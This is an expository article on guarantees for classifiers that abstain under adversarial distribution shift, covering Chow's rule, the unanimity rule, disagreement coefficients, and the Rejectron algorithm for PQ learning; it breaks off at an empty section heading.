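# Guarantees for classifiers that abstain when the input distribution shifts adversarially

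## What does a guarantee for an abstaining classifier promise?

A classifier is a rule that gives every input a label, such as "normal" or "abnormal" for a lung scan. A selective classifier can also abstain, so that the input goes to a person or to a slower and more expensive test. Chi-Keung Chow analysed this idea in 1957 for character recognition. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and studied its central trade-off, which is that a classifier can be right more often on the inputs it labels if it labels fewer of them.

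Much of the theory assumes that test inputs resemble training inputs, but in practice they often do not. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities of COVID-19 because its training data contained none, and spammers produce endless variants of explicit images to evade detectors. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that hold under such changes. These are proofs or computed numbers that limit how much a selective classifier gets wrong and how much it leaves unlabelled, even when an adversary picks the inputs. The value of a guarantee depends on which quantities it bounds and what the adversary is allowed to do.

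### Errors and rejections

Let h be the classifier and s the selector. The pair (h, s) accepts an input x and outputs h(x) when s(x) = 1, and abstains when s(x) = 0. Let f be the true labelling rule, P the distribution of training inputs and Q the distribution of test inputs.

Suppose the system receives 1,000 inputs from Q. It accepts 920, labelling 900 correctly and 20 wrongly, and rejects the other 80. It also rejects 10 of 1,000 fresh inputs from P. Four measures describe its behaviour.

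| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted error mass | Pr under Q that s(x) = 1 and h(x) ≠ f(x) | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Selective risk | accepted error mass ÷ accepted mass under Q | 20/920 ≈ 2.2% |
| Rejection rate under Q | Pr under Q that s(x) = 0 | 80/1,000 = 8% |
| Rejection rate under P | Pr under P that s(x) = 0 | 10/1,000 = 1% |

The two error figures nearly agree here only because the system accepts most inputs. If it rejected 960 of the 1,000 and mislabelled 20 of the remaining 40, the accepted error mass would still be 2%, but the selective risk would be 50%. A bound on accepted error mass therefore limits the selective risk only when the accepted mass also has a lower bound. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider selective risk suitable for a patient who knows that the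 system accepted her scan and wants to know how far to trust the label. For judging a system as a whole, they prefer the accepted error mass, the joint probability of acceptance and error, which they call generalized risk. Goldwasser and colleagues bound this quantity, so a theorem like theirs is more useful to the hospital assessing the system than to a patient assessing her own result.

Errors are also harder to measure than rejections. A held-out sample of unlabelled inputs is enough to estimate either rejection rate, but measuring errors under Q requires labels from Q, which may be impossible to get. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a message platform that trains on public messages but cannot label private ones for privacy reasons. A proof is therefore most useful for bounding errors.

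All four measures are averages over a population, so an 8% rejection rate could come entirely from one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where rejections would be unevenly distributed, such as in classifying gender from photographs of faces.

### Chow's single loss

Chow's alternative was to put errors and abstentions on one scale. A wrong label costs 1, an abstention costs a fixed amount α, and a correct label costs nothing. The expected loss under Q is then

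accepted error mass + α × rejection rate under Q.

With α = 0.1, the system in the example has a loss of 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.028. Abstaining on the 80 inputs added as much loss as eight errors would have, so it reduced the total loss only if h would have misclassified more than eight of them.

The same reasoning, applied to one input at a time, gives Chow's optimal rule, which is to abstain wherever the probability of error exceeds the abstention penalty α. With two labels, α must be below 1/2, because random guessing is wrong half the time and abstaining at a higher penalty would be worse than guessing. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that much the same rule is optimal if one instead maximizes the accepted mass with selective risk under a ceiling, or minimizes selective risk with accepted mass above a floor. In each case, an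 optimal solution accepts inputs whose error probability is below some threshold, rejects those above it, and where necessary decides at random for inputs exactly at the threshold. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had already solved a version with a cap on the abstention rate.

All of this assumes that we know the probability of error at each input. Suppose every input has one true label, given by a rule f. Someone who knew f would never err, and so would never abstain under Chow's rule. When the inputs shift, the reason to abstain is that we don't know f in regions the training data did not cover, and no estimate fitted to P measures that ignorance. The penalty α for abstaining still works fairly well for shifted inputs, but the error probability must be replaced by a worst case over the labelling rules that might be true.

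### What the adversary may change

Almost all the guarantees assume covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the rule f that labels them does not. This assumption is often reasonable but sometimes false. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that United States law defines an illegal image by its content alone, so new images do not change the rule, but a new law would.

In the most permissive setting, Q can be any distribution, even one that puts all its weight where P has none. It may arise naturally, or an adversary who knows f, P and the learning algorithm may choose it. The learner sees labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q.

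A white-box adversary acts later and knows more. The learner first fits h to the training data, and a test set is then drawn from P. The adversary sees that test set, f and the inner workings of h, and replaces any number of the test points with points of its choice. The learner then chooses s using the altered test set, which is still unlabelled. The adversary cannot see s in advance, but it can work out which s any test set would produce if the learning algorithm is deterministic.

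Most research on adversarial examples restricts the adversary much more, allowing it to replace an input x only with a nearby point, such as an image that differs from x by a tiny amount in each pixel. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) turns a base classifier h into a selective one that never abstains where h is robust to the allowed changes, and that gives a changed input a label only if h gives the original input the same one. This guarantees only agreement with h, so if h mislabels the original, any accepted label is wrong too. Allowing only small changes also excludes much of what real adversaries do. The spammers in Goldwasser and colleagues' example paste large coloured rectangles over their images without trying to hide them.

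Some guarantees allow Q to be any distribution within a stated distance of P, which is a middle case between allowing an arbitrary Q and allowing only a small change to each input. The most common distance in this field is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. For discrete inputs, it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all x. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common.

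Total variation distance also links the two rejection rates. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

rejection rate under Q ≤ rejection rate under P + total variation distance between P and Q.

The bound holds because one can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and then changing it with probability equal to the distance. Any rejected input from Q was therefore either a rejected input from P or a changed one. If the distance were 10% in the running example, where the rejection rate under P is 1%, the rate under Q would be at most 11%. For the white-box adversary, the fraction of test points it replaced is used instead of the distance.

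The bound can be very loose. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (OOD stands for out-of-distribution), take P uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and Q uniform on its lower half. Although the distance between them is large, at 1/2, Q gives no region more than twice the probability that P does. The error rate of any classifier therefore at most doubles, and a good classifier may not need to abstain at all. A shift does harm when it puts test mass where P has little or none.

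### Why errors alone are the wrong thing to bound

No classifier can be accurate on an arbitrary Q without abstaining, as a small example shows. Kalai and Kanade use the same example for a related purpose. There are two possible inputs, 1 and 2, and any of the four ways to label them with 0 or 1 could be the true one. P always produces input 1, while Q produces each input with probability 1/2. Training examples reveal the label of input 1 but nothing about the label of input 2, however many there are. Whatever label h gives to input 2, it is wrong for half of the possible labellings, and its error under Q is then 50%. If Q produced only input 2, the error would be 100%. A selector that abstains on input 2 makes no errors, rejects nothing from P, and rejects half of Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is also 1/2, so the bound on the rejection rate is exact in this example.

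More training data does not help, and neither does knowing that f is simple. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one input in ten thousand under P. An adversary who finds one such input can fill the whole test set with copies of it. Goldwasser and colleagues built such a test set from handwritten letters by repeating the ones that a trained classifier got wrong. Any selector fixed before the test inputs arrive is open to the same attack if it accepts even one input that the classifier mislabels. Their learner therefore looks at the unlabelled test inputs before it chooses s, because it may be unable to tell that a single input is suspicious, but a thousand copies of that input are easier to detect.

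A guarantee for an abstaining classifier has to limit rejections as well as errors, because a selector that rejects everything has an accepted error mass of zero against every adversary on the list. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) call a policy that always stops "trivially sound but useless" in *Learning When to Stop*, which studies systems that imitate an expert's actions and may halt partway through a task.

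A guarantee cannot simply limit rejections under Q. When P and Q share no inputs, rejecting the entire test set may be the only safe choice, and a learner that does so should not fail the guarantee. Guarantees therefore usually bound the rejection rate under P. The selector must accept nearly everything that looks like training data, and how much of Q it rejects depends on how far Q has moved from P. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias et al., 2026) still states the goal as a small probability under Q of accepting an input and misclassifying it, together with a small rejection rate under P, which is the definition of PQ learning. Chow's cost instead penalizes rejections under Q, but each adds a loss of only α, which may be far smaller than the loss for an error. A learner facing a wholly unfamiliar test set can therefore reject all of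 it with an average loss of α.

### What the learner knows about f

If f could be any function, the training data would not determine the label of any other point. Learning theory therefore assumes a class F of candidate classifiers. The data are realizable when some classifier in F agrees with all the training and test labels. The version space V is the set of classifiers in F that agree with every training label, so in the realizable case V contains f, but the learner does not know which classifier in V it is.

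Let F be the set of rules on the number line that assign label 1 to inputs at or above some cut-off t and label 0 to inputs below it. Suppose the largest training input with label 0 is 3, and the smallest with label 1 is 5. V then contains every rule with a cut-off above 3 and up to 5. These rules all label 2 as 0 and 6 as 1, but they disagree on 3.7.

The amount of data needed to shrink V depends on the VC dimension d of F, the size of the largest set of points that F can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules have d = 1, because no cut-off gives label 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one. Intervals, with label 1 inside and 0 outside, have d = 2, because they can label any two distinct points in all four ways but cannot give three points in a row the labels 1, 0, 1. For a learner with n training examples, Kalai and Kanade show that any two classifiers in V differ, in expectation,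 on at most a fraction 2d·log₂(2n)/n of n fresh inputs from P. For intervals, this bound is about 4.4% with 1,000 examples and about 0.6% with 10,000. There is no such bound under Q, since classifiers in V may agree on most inputs from P and still disagree on many from Q.

Algorithms also need a way to search F. Many papers assume an ERM (empirical risk minimization) oracle, a subroutine that takes any labelled dataset and returns the classifier in F with the fewest errors on it. If the training data is realizable, this classifier is in V. The assumption is strong because, as Kalai and Kanade note, the task is NP-hard even for classes as simple as disjunctions, which are rules like "label 1 if any of these features is present". No fast method is known or expected for NP-hard tasks. Practitioners use ordinary neural network training instead, and the guarantee then no longer formally applies.

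### Linear programs, duality and relaxation

In the earlier example of cut-off rules, suppose h uses the cut-off 4. Of 1,000 test inputs, 30 lie between 3 and 4 (group A), 20 lie between 4 and 5 (group B), and all of V agrees on the rest. How many errors could h make if it accepted every input?

Let u and v be the fractions of groups A and B that h gets wrong, so h makes 30u + 20v errors. h can err only on A if the true cut-off is below 4, and only on B if it is above 4. One of u and v is therefore always zero, and the worst case is 30 errors.

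That took no effort because there were two groups. With thousands of test points and a richer class, the possible patterns of error form a ragged set that no one can search exhaustively. Even here the set is awkward. It consists of two line segments that meet in a corner, and it is not convex: the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to it, but the point halfway between them does not. A convex relaxation replaces such a set by a larger convex one that is easier to search. One candidate consists of all u and v, neither of them negative, with

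2u + v ≤ 2 and u + 2v ≤ 2.

Every possible pattern satisfies both inequalities. Maximizing 30u + 20v under them is a linear program, meaning that the objective and the constraints are all linear, and computers solve very large linear programs quickly. The maximum here is 33⅓, at u = v = 2/3. No cut-off rule produces that pattern, so the answer is too pessimistic, but it is still a valid upper bound because the search covered every possible pattern.

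Duality lets us check the answer with only multiplication and addition, without trusting the software that found it. Adding the two inequalities and multiplying by 10 gives 30u + 30v ≤ 40. Since v is not negative, 30u + 20v cannot exceed 40. Better weights give a better bound. For example, 40/3 times the first inequality plus 10/3 times the second gives 30u + 20v ≤ 33⅓. Finding the best weights is itself a linear program, the dual of the original one. Any admissible weights prove an upper bound, and for a linear program with a finite optimum, the best weights prove the exact optimum.

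No choice of weights will bring 33⅓ down to 30, because the gap comes from the relaxation. The single inequality u + v ≤ 1 gives a tighter convex set that still contains every real pattern, and the maximum over that set is exactly 30. In two dimensions there is no reason to use a looser set. In thousands of dimensions, the tightest convex set may need more inequalities than anyone could write down, so we have to find a set that is manageable and not too loose.

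The selector can also be relaxed. Kalai and Kanade let s abstain on each test point with a probability between 0 and 1, instead of requiring a yes-or-no decision. Fractional values cause no problem here because the selector can abstain at random with the given probability.

### When a number is a certificate

The figure of 33⅓ is a certificate that, if f is a cut-off rule and the training labels are correct, h makes at most 33 errors on these 1,000 inputs, however the adversary chose them. This is an accepted error mass of at most 3.3% on this test set. The learner can compute the bound from the training data, the unlabelled test inputs and h. Kalai and Kanade stress the same feature of their own method, which minimizes the largest loss that any classifier in V could cause. They write that this largest loss has "no unknowns", and the true loss cannot exceed it because f belongs to V. The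 learner can also compute how further abstention would change the bound. Rejecting group A lowers the worst case to 20 errors but adds 30 rejections.

The 2% in the first example lacks this property because it came from counting errors on one labelled sample from one Q, and the adversary may choose a different Q next time. A failed attempt to break a system is even weaker evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all of them. Attacks are still useful alongside a certificate, because a successful one shows that the worst case is at least that bad. A true cut-off just above 3 would make h wrong on all 30 inputs of group A. The worst case is therefore between 30 errors and the certificate's bound of 33, so the bound is at most 3 too high.

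Theorems about learning algorithms often hold only in expectation or with high probability over the random draw of the data, and they may contain quantities the learner does not know, such as the total variation distance between P and Q. A designer can use such a theorem to predict how good the results should be if the shift is mild, but it does not provide a numerical guarantee for a particular test set.

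A certificate is also valid only if its assumptions hold, and computing it does not test them. Suppose the true rule also gave label 0 to inputs between 6 and 7, and no training example fell in that range. The linear program would still return 33⅓, and h could be wrong on every test input there.

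## When can every accepted label be proved correct?

In the cut-off example, the classifiers in the version space V agree on every test input except the 50 between 3 and 5, so h could err only on those 50. A selector that rejects them makes no errors. For any class F, a selector can likewise avoid errors by accepting x only if every classifier in V gives it the same label. That label is correct because f is in V.

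This argument does not depend on the input distribution, so the accepted error mass is zero under every Q. The selector depends only on the training data and F, so an adversary may know it before choosing the test inputs. Even then, the adversary can only cause rejections, because the selector never accepts a mislabelled input.

### Origins of the rule

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied a learner that outputs a program that can answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner reliable if every "Yes" and "No" is correct. They call it useful if, with high probability over the training examples, the program answers "I don't know" on only a small fraction of inputs from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, a reliable learner's program may answer "I don't know" much more often, but its "Yes" and "No" answers will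 still be correct.

One example is a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a dependent. A teacher breaks the rule into parts, such as "under 19 or in college", and each part uses AND or OR to join two quantities the learner already has. These formulas are few enough to list, so the learner keeps all the ones that fit the examples. The final program answers only if, for every part, the remaining formulas agree. It can therefore answer "I don't know" instead of guessing about a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died.

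El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the unanimity rule for arbitrary classes and proved that no rule with the same guarantee accepts more inputs. Suppose a learner accepts x although two classifiers in V label it differently. One of the two gives x a different label from the learner's, and neither the training data nor the unlabelled test inputs rule out that this classifier is f. Methods that choose abstentions for a whole test set can therefore accept more inputs only if they risk some errors.

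### Two linear programs for each test point

V is usually infinite, so a learner cannot check each classifier in turn. El-Yaniv and Wiener use two searches instead. The learner adds x to the training data with one label and searches F for a classifier that fits all the data, then repeats the search with the other label. If both searches succeed, classifiers in V give x different labels, and the selector rejects x. If only one succeeds, the label used in that search is the only possible one.

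The selector therefore accepts a label when a search finds no fit, which proves the label correct only if no fit exists. An ERM oracle would find any fit that exists, but ordinary neural network training may miss one that other weights would achieve, and the selector would then accept a label without proof. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, leave an efficient implementation for neural networks as an open problem.

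For linear separators, if a search for one that fits the training labels fails, it also yields a proof that none exists. A separator through the origin has a weight vector w and labels x positive if w·x > 0 and negative if w·x < 0, where w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Multiplying w by a positive number changes no label, so we can require w·x ≥ 1 for every positive training point and w·x ≤ −1 for every negative one. These inequalities are linear in w, so finding a w that satisfies them all is a linear feasibility problem, which is a linear program with nothing to optimize.

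Suppose the training points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both positive. Every w in the version space can then be scaled so that

w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1.

To test the point (2, 1), the learner first tries the positive label, which w = (1, 1) satisfies. The negative label would require 2w₁ + w₂ ≤ −1, but adding twice the first training inequality to the second gives 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 3, so no such w exists. With the multipliers 2 and 1, anyone can check by hand the proof that (2, 1) is positive.

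No label for the point (1, −1) can be proved correct, so the selector must reject it. The weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both fit the training data, but the first gives w·x = 1 and the second gives −1.

The same method works in any number of dimensions. Write y = +1 for a positive label and y = −1 for a negative one. By linear programming duality, the training data force the label y on x exactly when there are multipliers λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative, with

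y·x = λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λₙyₙxₙ.

For any w in V, every yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is positive, so the dot product of w with the right side is positive. Its dot product with the left side, y(w·x), is therefore positive too, so every classifier in V gives x the label y.

In the example, the selector accepts any point whose two coordinates have the same sign, however far it lies from the training data. For instance, it accepts (2000, 1000) with multipliers 2000 and 1000. Only the assumption about F justifies extrapolating this far. If F also contained separators that miss the origin, it would include the rule "positive if the coordinates sum to less than 2", which fits both training points but labels (2, 1) negative. The selector would then have to reject (2, 1).

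Balcan and colleagues extend the rule to an adversary who moves an input x to a nearby point z to make the system mislabel x. For linear separators, the extra certificate is a radius, the distance from z to the nearest point on which separators in V disagree. At (2, 1) the radius is 1, because the disputed region begins just below the horizontal axis. If the adversary moved the input by less than 1, the original was also positive. Usual robustness certificates guarantee only that the label does not change, so it may still be wrong. The radius is harder to compute than the label because the search is over two unknown separators and an unknown point at once, which is no longer a linear program.

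### The effect of a wrong training label

Suppose the true separator f has weights (1, 2), but someone mistakenly records (0, 1) as negative. The version space V now requires w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≤ −1. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives w₁ − w₂ ≥ 2, so the learner accepts (1, −1) as positive with multipliers 1 and 1. The true label is negative. The arithmetic is correct, but the wrong label has excluded f from V. If the wrong label contradicts the others, V is empty and the learner can detect that something is wrong.

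To fix this, Balcan and colleagues enlarge V to include every classifier in F whose error rate on the training data is at most some tolerance ν, and accept a point only if all of these classifiers agree on its label. They prove that the accepted points again form the largest region on which any learner can guarantee agreement with every classifier in the enlarged V. If f is in F and at most a fraction ν of the training labels are wrong, then f is in the enlarged V, so every accepted label is again correct.

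Allowing for wrong labels causes rejections that more data will not remove. Suppose the designer of a cut-off rule allows for 10 wrong labels among 1,000 training examples, but all the labels are right. The learner must keep every cut-off that mislabels at most 10 examples. The disputed region then contains 20 training examples, 10 on each side of the true cut-off, which is about 2% of P. With a million examples and the same 1% tolerance, it would still be about 2%. For linear separators, the tolerance also rules out the simple test above. The learner must now decide whether some separator makes few enough errors, which is computationally hard in general.

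If no classifier in F is perfect, the guarantee has to change. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) show that a learner can match the best classifier in F on every point it accepts, and that the rejected mass shrinks as the data grow if the noise meets a certain condition. Their exact method requires minimizing error on noisy data, so they approximate it. Matching the best classifier is a much weaker guarantee when the distribution shifts, because the classifier with the fewest errors under P may be wrong on most of Q.

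### How much of a shifted distribution the rule accepts

With clean labels and f in F, it remains only to bound how much the selector rejects. An adversary can put all of Q where the classifiers in V disagree, so the bound has to depend on how Q compares with P. Total variation distance can be too crude a comparison. Balcan and colleagues give the example of P uniform on a sphere of radius 1 and Q uniform on a sphere of radius 2, both centred at the origin. Their total variation distance is 1, which makes the resulting bound on the rejection rate useless. But a linear separator through the origin labels a point by its direction alone, so the selector rejects the same fraction of Q as of P.

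Their measure looks only at disagreement. Let B(r) be the set of classifiers in F that differ from f on at most a fraction r of P, and let D(r) be the set of inputs on which some two classifiers in B(r) disagree. The disagreement coefficient from P to Q is

Θ(ε) = the supremum, over all r > ε, of Pr under Q that x is in D(r), divided by r.

It measures how much of Q can be in dispute among classifiers that are nearly right under P. With n ≥ (c/ε²)(d + ln(1/δ)) training examples, where c is a constant, Balcan and colleagues prove that

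expected accepted mass under Q ≥ 1 − Θ(ε)·ε − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in V differs from f on at most a fraction ε of P. When this holds, all of V lies in B(ε), so any rejected point lies in D(ε). By definition, D(ε) has probability at most Θ(ε)·ε under Q.

Cut-off rules show how the coefficient behaves. Let P be uniform from −1/2 to 1/2, with the true cut-off at 0 and all candidate cut-offs in the same range. The classifiers in B(r) have cut-offs between −r and r, and they disagree only on inputs in that range. The coefficient is 2 for P and 1 if Q is uniform from −1 to 1, so this shift halves the bound on rejections. If Q is uniform from −0.01 to 0.01, the coefficient is 100 for small ε, because all of Q's mass is close to the true cut-off. With ε = 0.001, the bound then allows the selector to reject up to 10% of Q.

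For linear separators, Balcan and colleagues bound the coefficient when P and Q are both isotropic and log-concave. Isotropic means that the mean is zero, every coordinate has variance 1, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the density is a concave function, as it is for a Gaussian or for a uniform distribution on a convex body. For separators through the origin in d dimensions, whose VC dimension is also d, the coefficient is

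Θ(ε) = O(√d · log(d/ε)).

A separator that nearly agrees with f under P must have almost the same direction as f. It can therefore disagree with f only at points close to f's boundary or very far from the origin, and an isotropic log-concave Q puts little mass in either place.

With d = 100 and ε = 0.001, √d · ε · log(d/ε) is about 0.12, so the rejection rate under Q is at most about 12% times an unspecified constant, plus δ. With δ = 0.01, the stated sample size is about 100 million times c. This is larger than necessary, because the condition with ε² does not use the fact that the labels are noise-free. El-Yaniv and Wiener quote a standard bound for noise-free data, under which every classifier in V has error at most (2/n)(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(2/δ)) under P. With that bound, the same proof gives ε = 0.001 from about 2.4 million examples.

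Balcan and colleagues also allow densities that are nearly log-concave, but in 100 dimensions the density may fall short of the log-concave condition by a factor of only about 0.25%. A further theorem lets Q have fatter tails, and the logarithm in the bound then becomes a power of 1/ε with an exponent of at most 1/(d + 3). The zero mean and fixed covariance restrict the result more. Real shifts often move the mean, which these bounds on the coefficient do not cover, although Balcan and colleagues treat one such case separately.

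A learner cannot compute Θ(ε) because it depends on f and Q, but once the test inputs arrive, the learner can run the two linear programs on each one and count the rejections.

### Cases where the rule rejects everything

The unanimity rule can also fail without any shift. Let F be the set of intervals on the number line, with label 1 inside and 0 outside, and suppose that all the training labels are 0. Take any point x that is not in the training set. An interval around x short enough to miss every training point fits the data and gives x the label 1. Another interval that misses both x and every training point also fits the data, but gives x the label 0. V contains both classifiers, so the selector rejects x. If P has a density, the selector therefore rejects a new point drawn from P with probability 1, however large the training set is.

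Such a training set is to be expected when positive inputs are rare. If the true interval has probability 0.1% under P, 1,000 training examples contain no positives about 37% of the time. But if the training set contains a few positives, every interval in V must cover all of them and stop before the nearest negatives, so they disagree only in the two gaps around the ends of the true interval. With 1,000 examples, those gaps have a total probability of about 0.4% under P on average.

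The problem shows up in the disagreement coefficient. If f labels everything 0, B(r) contains short intervals around every point of the line, so D(r) is the whole line and Θ(ε) is 1/ε. The lower bound on the accepted mass is then 1 − 1 − δ, which is below zero.

Linear separators can fail in the same way. El-Yaniv and Wiener place P on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, with the true separator running between them. For any new point on an arc, some line separates that point from the training points on its own arc and still fits all the training labels. The selector therefore rejects every new point, however many examples it has seen. They also prove that linear separators have a vanishing rejection rate when P is a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians, but their bound scales with (log n)^(d²)/n. With a million examples, this is about 0.04 in two dimensions and about 18,000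 in three, so the bound is informative only in very low dimensions.

Finite classes always escape total rejection in the end. For a class of |F| classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

rejection rate under P ≤ (|F|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 100 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.7%. A learner that never abstains has a similar bound on its error, but with ln|F| in place of |F|·ln 2, which gives about 0.09%. The difference grows very large for large classes, and it is not an artefact of the proof. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with a class in which each classifier labels exactly one input positive. Each negative example eliminates only one classifier, and while at least two remain, the selector must reject every input that any of them labels positive.

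In the interval example, the classifiers in V disagree about every new point, so the unanimity rule accepts no inputs from P. But by Kalai and Kanade's bound, each of these classifiers has a small expected error under P, so a learner that tolerated a few errors could accept every input from P.

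## Can errors and rejections both be bounded for an arbitrary test distribution?

In the interval example, where all the training labels are 0, the unanimity rule rejects every new point. Goldwasser and colleagues show how a learner can accept most of these points if it tolerates a few errors. Let h be the classifier that labels everything 0. The training points cut the line into gaps, and the true interval lies inside a single gap because it contains no training point. The learner rejects every gap that holds more than k test points and accepts the rest. Wherever the true interval lies, h mislabels at most k accepted test points.

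With 1,000 training points, 1,000 test points and k = 20, at most 2% of the test points are both accepted and misclassified. If the test points come from P, and P has a density, the chance that any gap holds more than 20 of them is below 0.05%, so the selector almost always accepts everything. If an adversary packs 500 test points into one gap, the selector rejects all 500. Nothing in the training data distinguishes that gap from the others, so the learner needs the unlabelled test inputs to find it.

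### The two guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to any class F of finite VC dimension, and named the goal PQ learning after the two distributions. A PQ learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, its output must satisfy

rejection rate under P + accepted error mass under Q ≤ ε

for every P, every Q and every f in F. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

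The rejection rate under P is at most ε, so by the bound given earlier, the rejection rate under Q is at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) points out that this limit equals ε when P = Q and weakens gradually as the two distributions overlap less.

A second bound is often much tighter. Consider only the inputs to which Q gives at most K times the probability that P does. Summing over the rejected ones shows that

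rejected mass under Q among these inputs ≤ K × rejection rate under P.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier of edible mushrooms. P is uniform over 100 species, and Q is uniform over ten, nine of them from the training data and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so the first bound allows the selector to reject 91% of Q even if it rejects nothing from P. But a selector that rejects nothing from P accepts all nine known species and rejects at most the new one, which is 10% of Q. If it also rejected one known species, which is 1% of P, it would reject at most another 10% of Q, since K is 10.

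One selector can also cover several test distributions. The learner mixes equal shares of unlabelled inputs from P and from k test distributions, and treats the mixture as Q with the limit ε/(k + 1). The error rates under P and all k test distributions, plus the rejection rate under P, then sum to at most ε.

### How Rejectron works

Rejectron, the algorithm that achieves PQ learning, looks for other classifiers that could be the true rule but disagree with h on many test points.

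1. Fit h to the training data with the ERM oracle, and accept every input.
2. Search F for the rival g with the highest score. The score is the fraction of test points that the selector still accepts and on which g differs from h, minus W times the fraction of training points on which g differs from h.
3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise reject every input on which g and h differ, and return to step 2.

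The weight W is n + 1, so a single disagreement with h on the training data lowers a rival's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than any rival can gain on the test points. Since h itself scores 0, the winning rival must agree with h on all the training data. In the realizable case, every rival that causes a rejection therefore belongs to V, and the selector never rejects a training point.

In the earlier cut-off example, h has its cut-off at 4, and V contains every cut-off above 3 and up to 5. Of the 1,000 test points, 30 lie between 3 and 4 and 20 lie between 4 and 5. The threshold ε is 2.5%. The classifier in V that disagrees most with h has its cut-off just above 3. It differs from h on 30 points, or 3%, so Rejectron rejects those points. On the remaining points, the classifier that disagrees most with h has its cut-off at 5. It differs on 20 points, or 2%, so Rejectron stops. Rejectron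 has rejected 30 points and makes at most 20 errors, whereas the unanimity rule would reject all 50 and make none.

The search in step 2 takes one call to the ERM oracle. The learner builds an artificial dataset that contains each training point W times, with h's label, and each accepted test point once, with the opposite of h's label. A classifier's error count on this dataset equals the number of accepted test points minus n times its score, so the classifier with the fewest errors is the rival with the highest score.

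This requires a stronger oracle than fitting h did. The flipped labels are artificial, and usually no classifier in F fits them all, so the oracle must minimize errors on inconsistent data even when the real data are realizable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the method needs this oracle even when P is a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian, although later algorithms avoid it for some classes and training distributions.

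### Where the square root comes from

The bound on errors follows from the stopping rule. In the realizable case, f is one of the candidates in F and agrees with h on every training point, so the score of f is the fraction of test points that the selector accepts and h mislabels. When Rejectron stops, no score exceeds ε, so this fraction is at most ε. The argument involves no probability and holds for every test set. The highest score when Rejectron stops is therefore a guaranteed upper bound on this fraction, given only realizability and correct training labels.

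The number of rounds limits how much is rejected. Each round that rejects anything removes more than a fraction ε of the test points, so there are fewer than 1/ε such rounds. With high probability, any two classifiers in V differ on at most order (d log n)/n of P, and each round removes no more than that. Together, the rounds therefore remove at most order (d log n)/(εn) of P. Lowering ε lowers the bound on errors but raises the bound on rejections. The two bounds are of the same order when ε is of order √((d log n)/n), which is √(d/n) up to logarithmic factors.

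Goldwasser and colleagues obtain exact constants by counting. Suppose we draw 2n points from P and split them at random into a training half and a fresh half. F can label the 2n points in at most (2n)^d ways, so h and T rivals can produce at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) different sets of rejected points. If a given set has m points, the chance that all of them fall in the fresh half is at most 2^(−m). Adding up these chances shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

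rejected fraction of the fresh half ≤ (1/n)·((2d/ε)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)).

Setting ε = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n makes the limits on errors and rejections both equal to ε. For intervals, with d = 2 and δ = 0.01, ε is about 7.6% with 10,000 examples and 0.9% with a million. The limits can also differ. With a million examples, a 1% limit on errors gives a limit of about 0.84% on rejections, and a 0.1% limit on errors raises the rejection limit to 8.4%.

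These figures apply to a given test set, and the constants are larger for future inputs from Q. With 10,000 examples, the theorem limits rejections under P to about 13% and errors under Q to about 26%. With a million, the limits are about 1.5% and 3.1%. The proof allows for up to 1/ε rounds, but a real run may stop after one or two, so a designer can often get a tighter estimate of the rejection rate by measuring it on held-out inputs from P.

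A learner that knew P and Q would face the same trade-off if it used the obvious selector, which rejects x whenever Q(x) > P(x)/ε. This selector rejects less than ε of P. On accepted inputs, Q is at most P/ε, so the errors of h grow by a factor of at most 1/ε. If h has error d/n under P, its accepted error mass under Q is at most d/(εn), and balancing this against ε again gives √(d/n). Rejectron matches this rate up to logarithms without knowing either distribution. It could not have estimated them first, because on a domain of |X| inputs, a learner with far fewer than √|X| samples cannot tell whether P and Q are identical or share no inputs. In both cases the samples will probably contain no repeats.

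### Test sets chosen by an adversary

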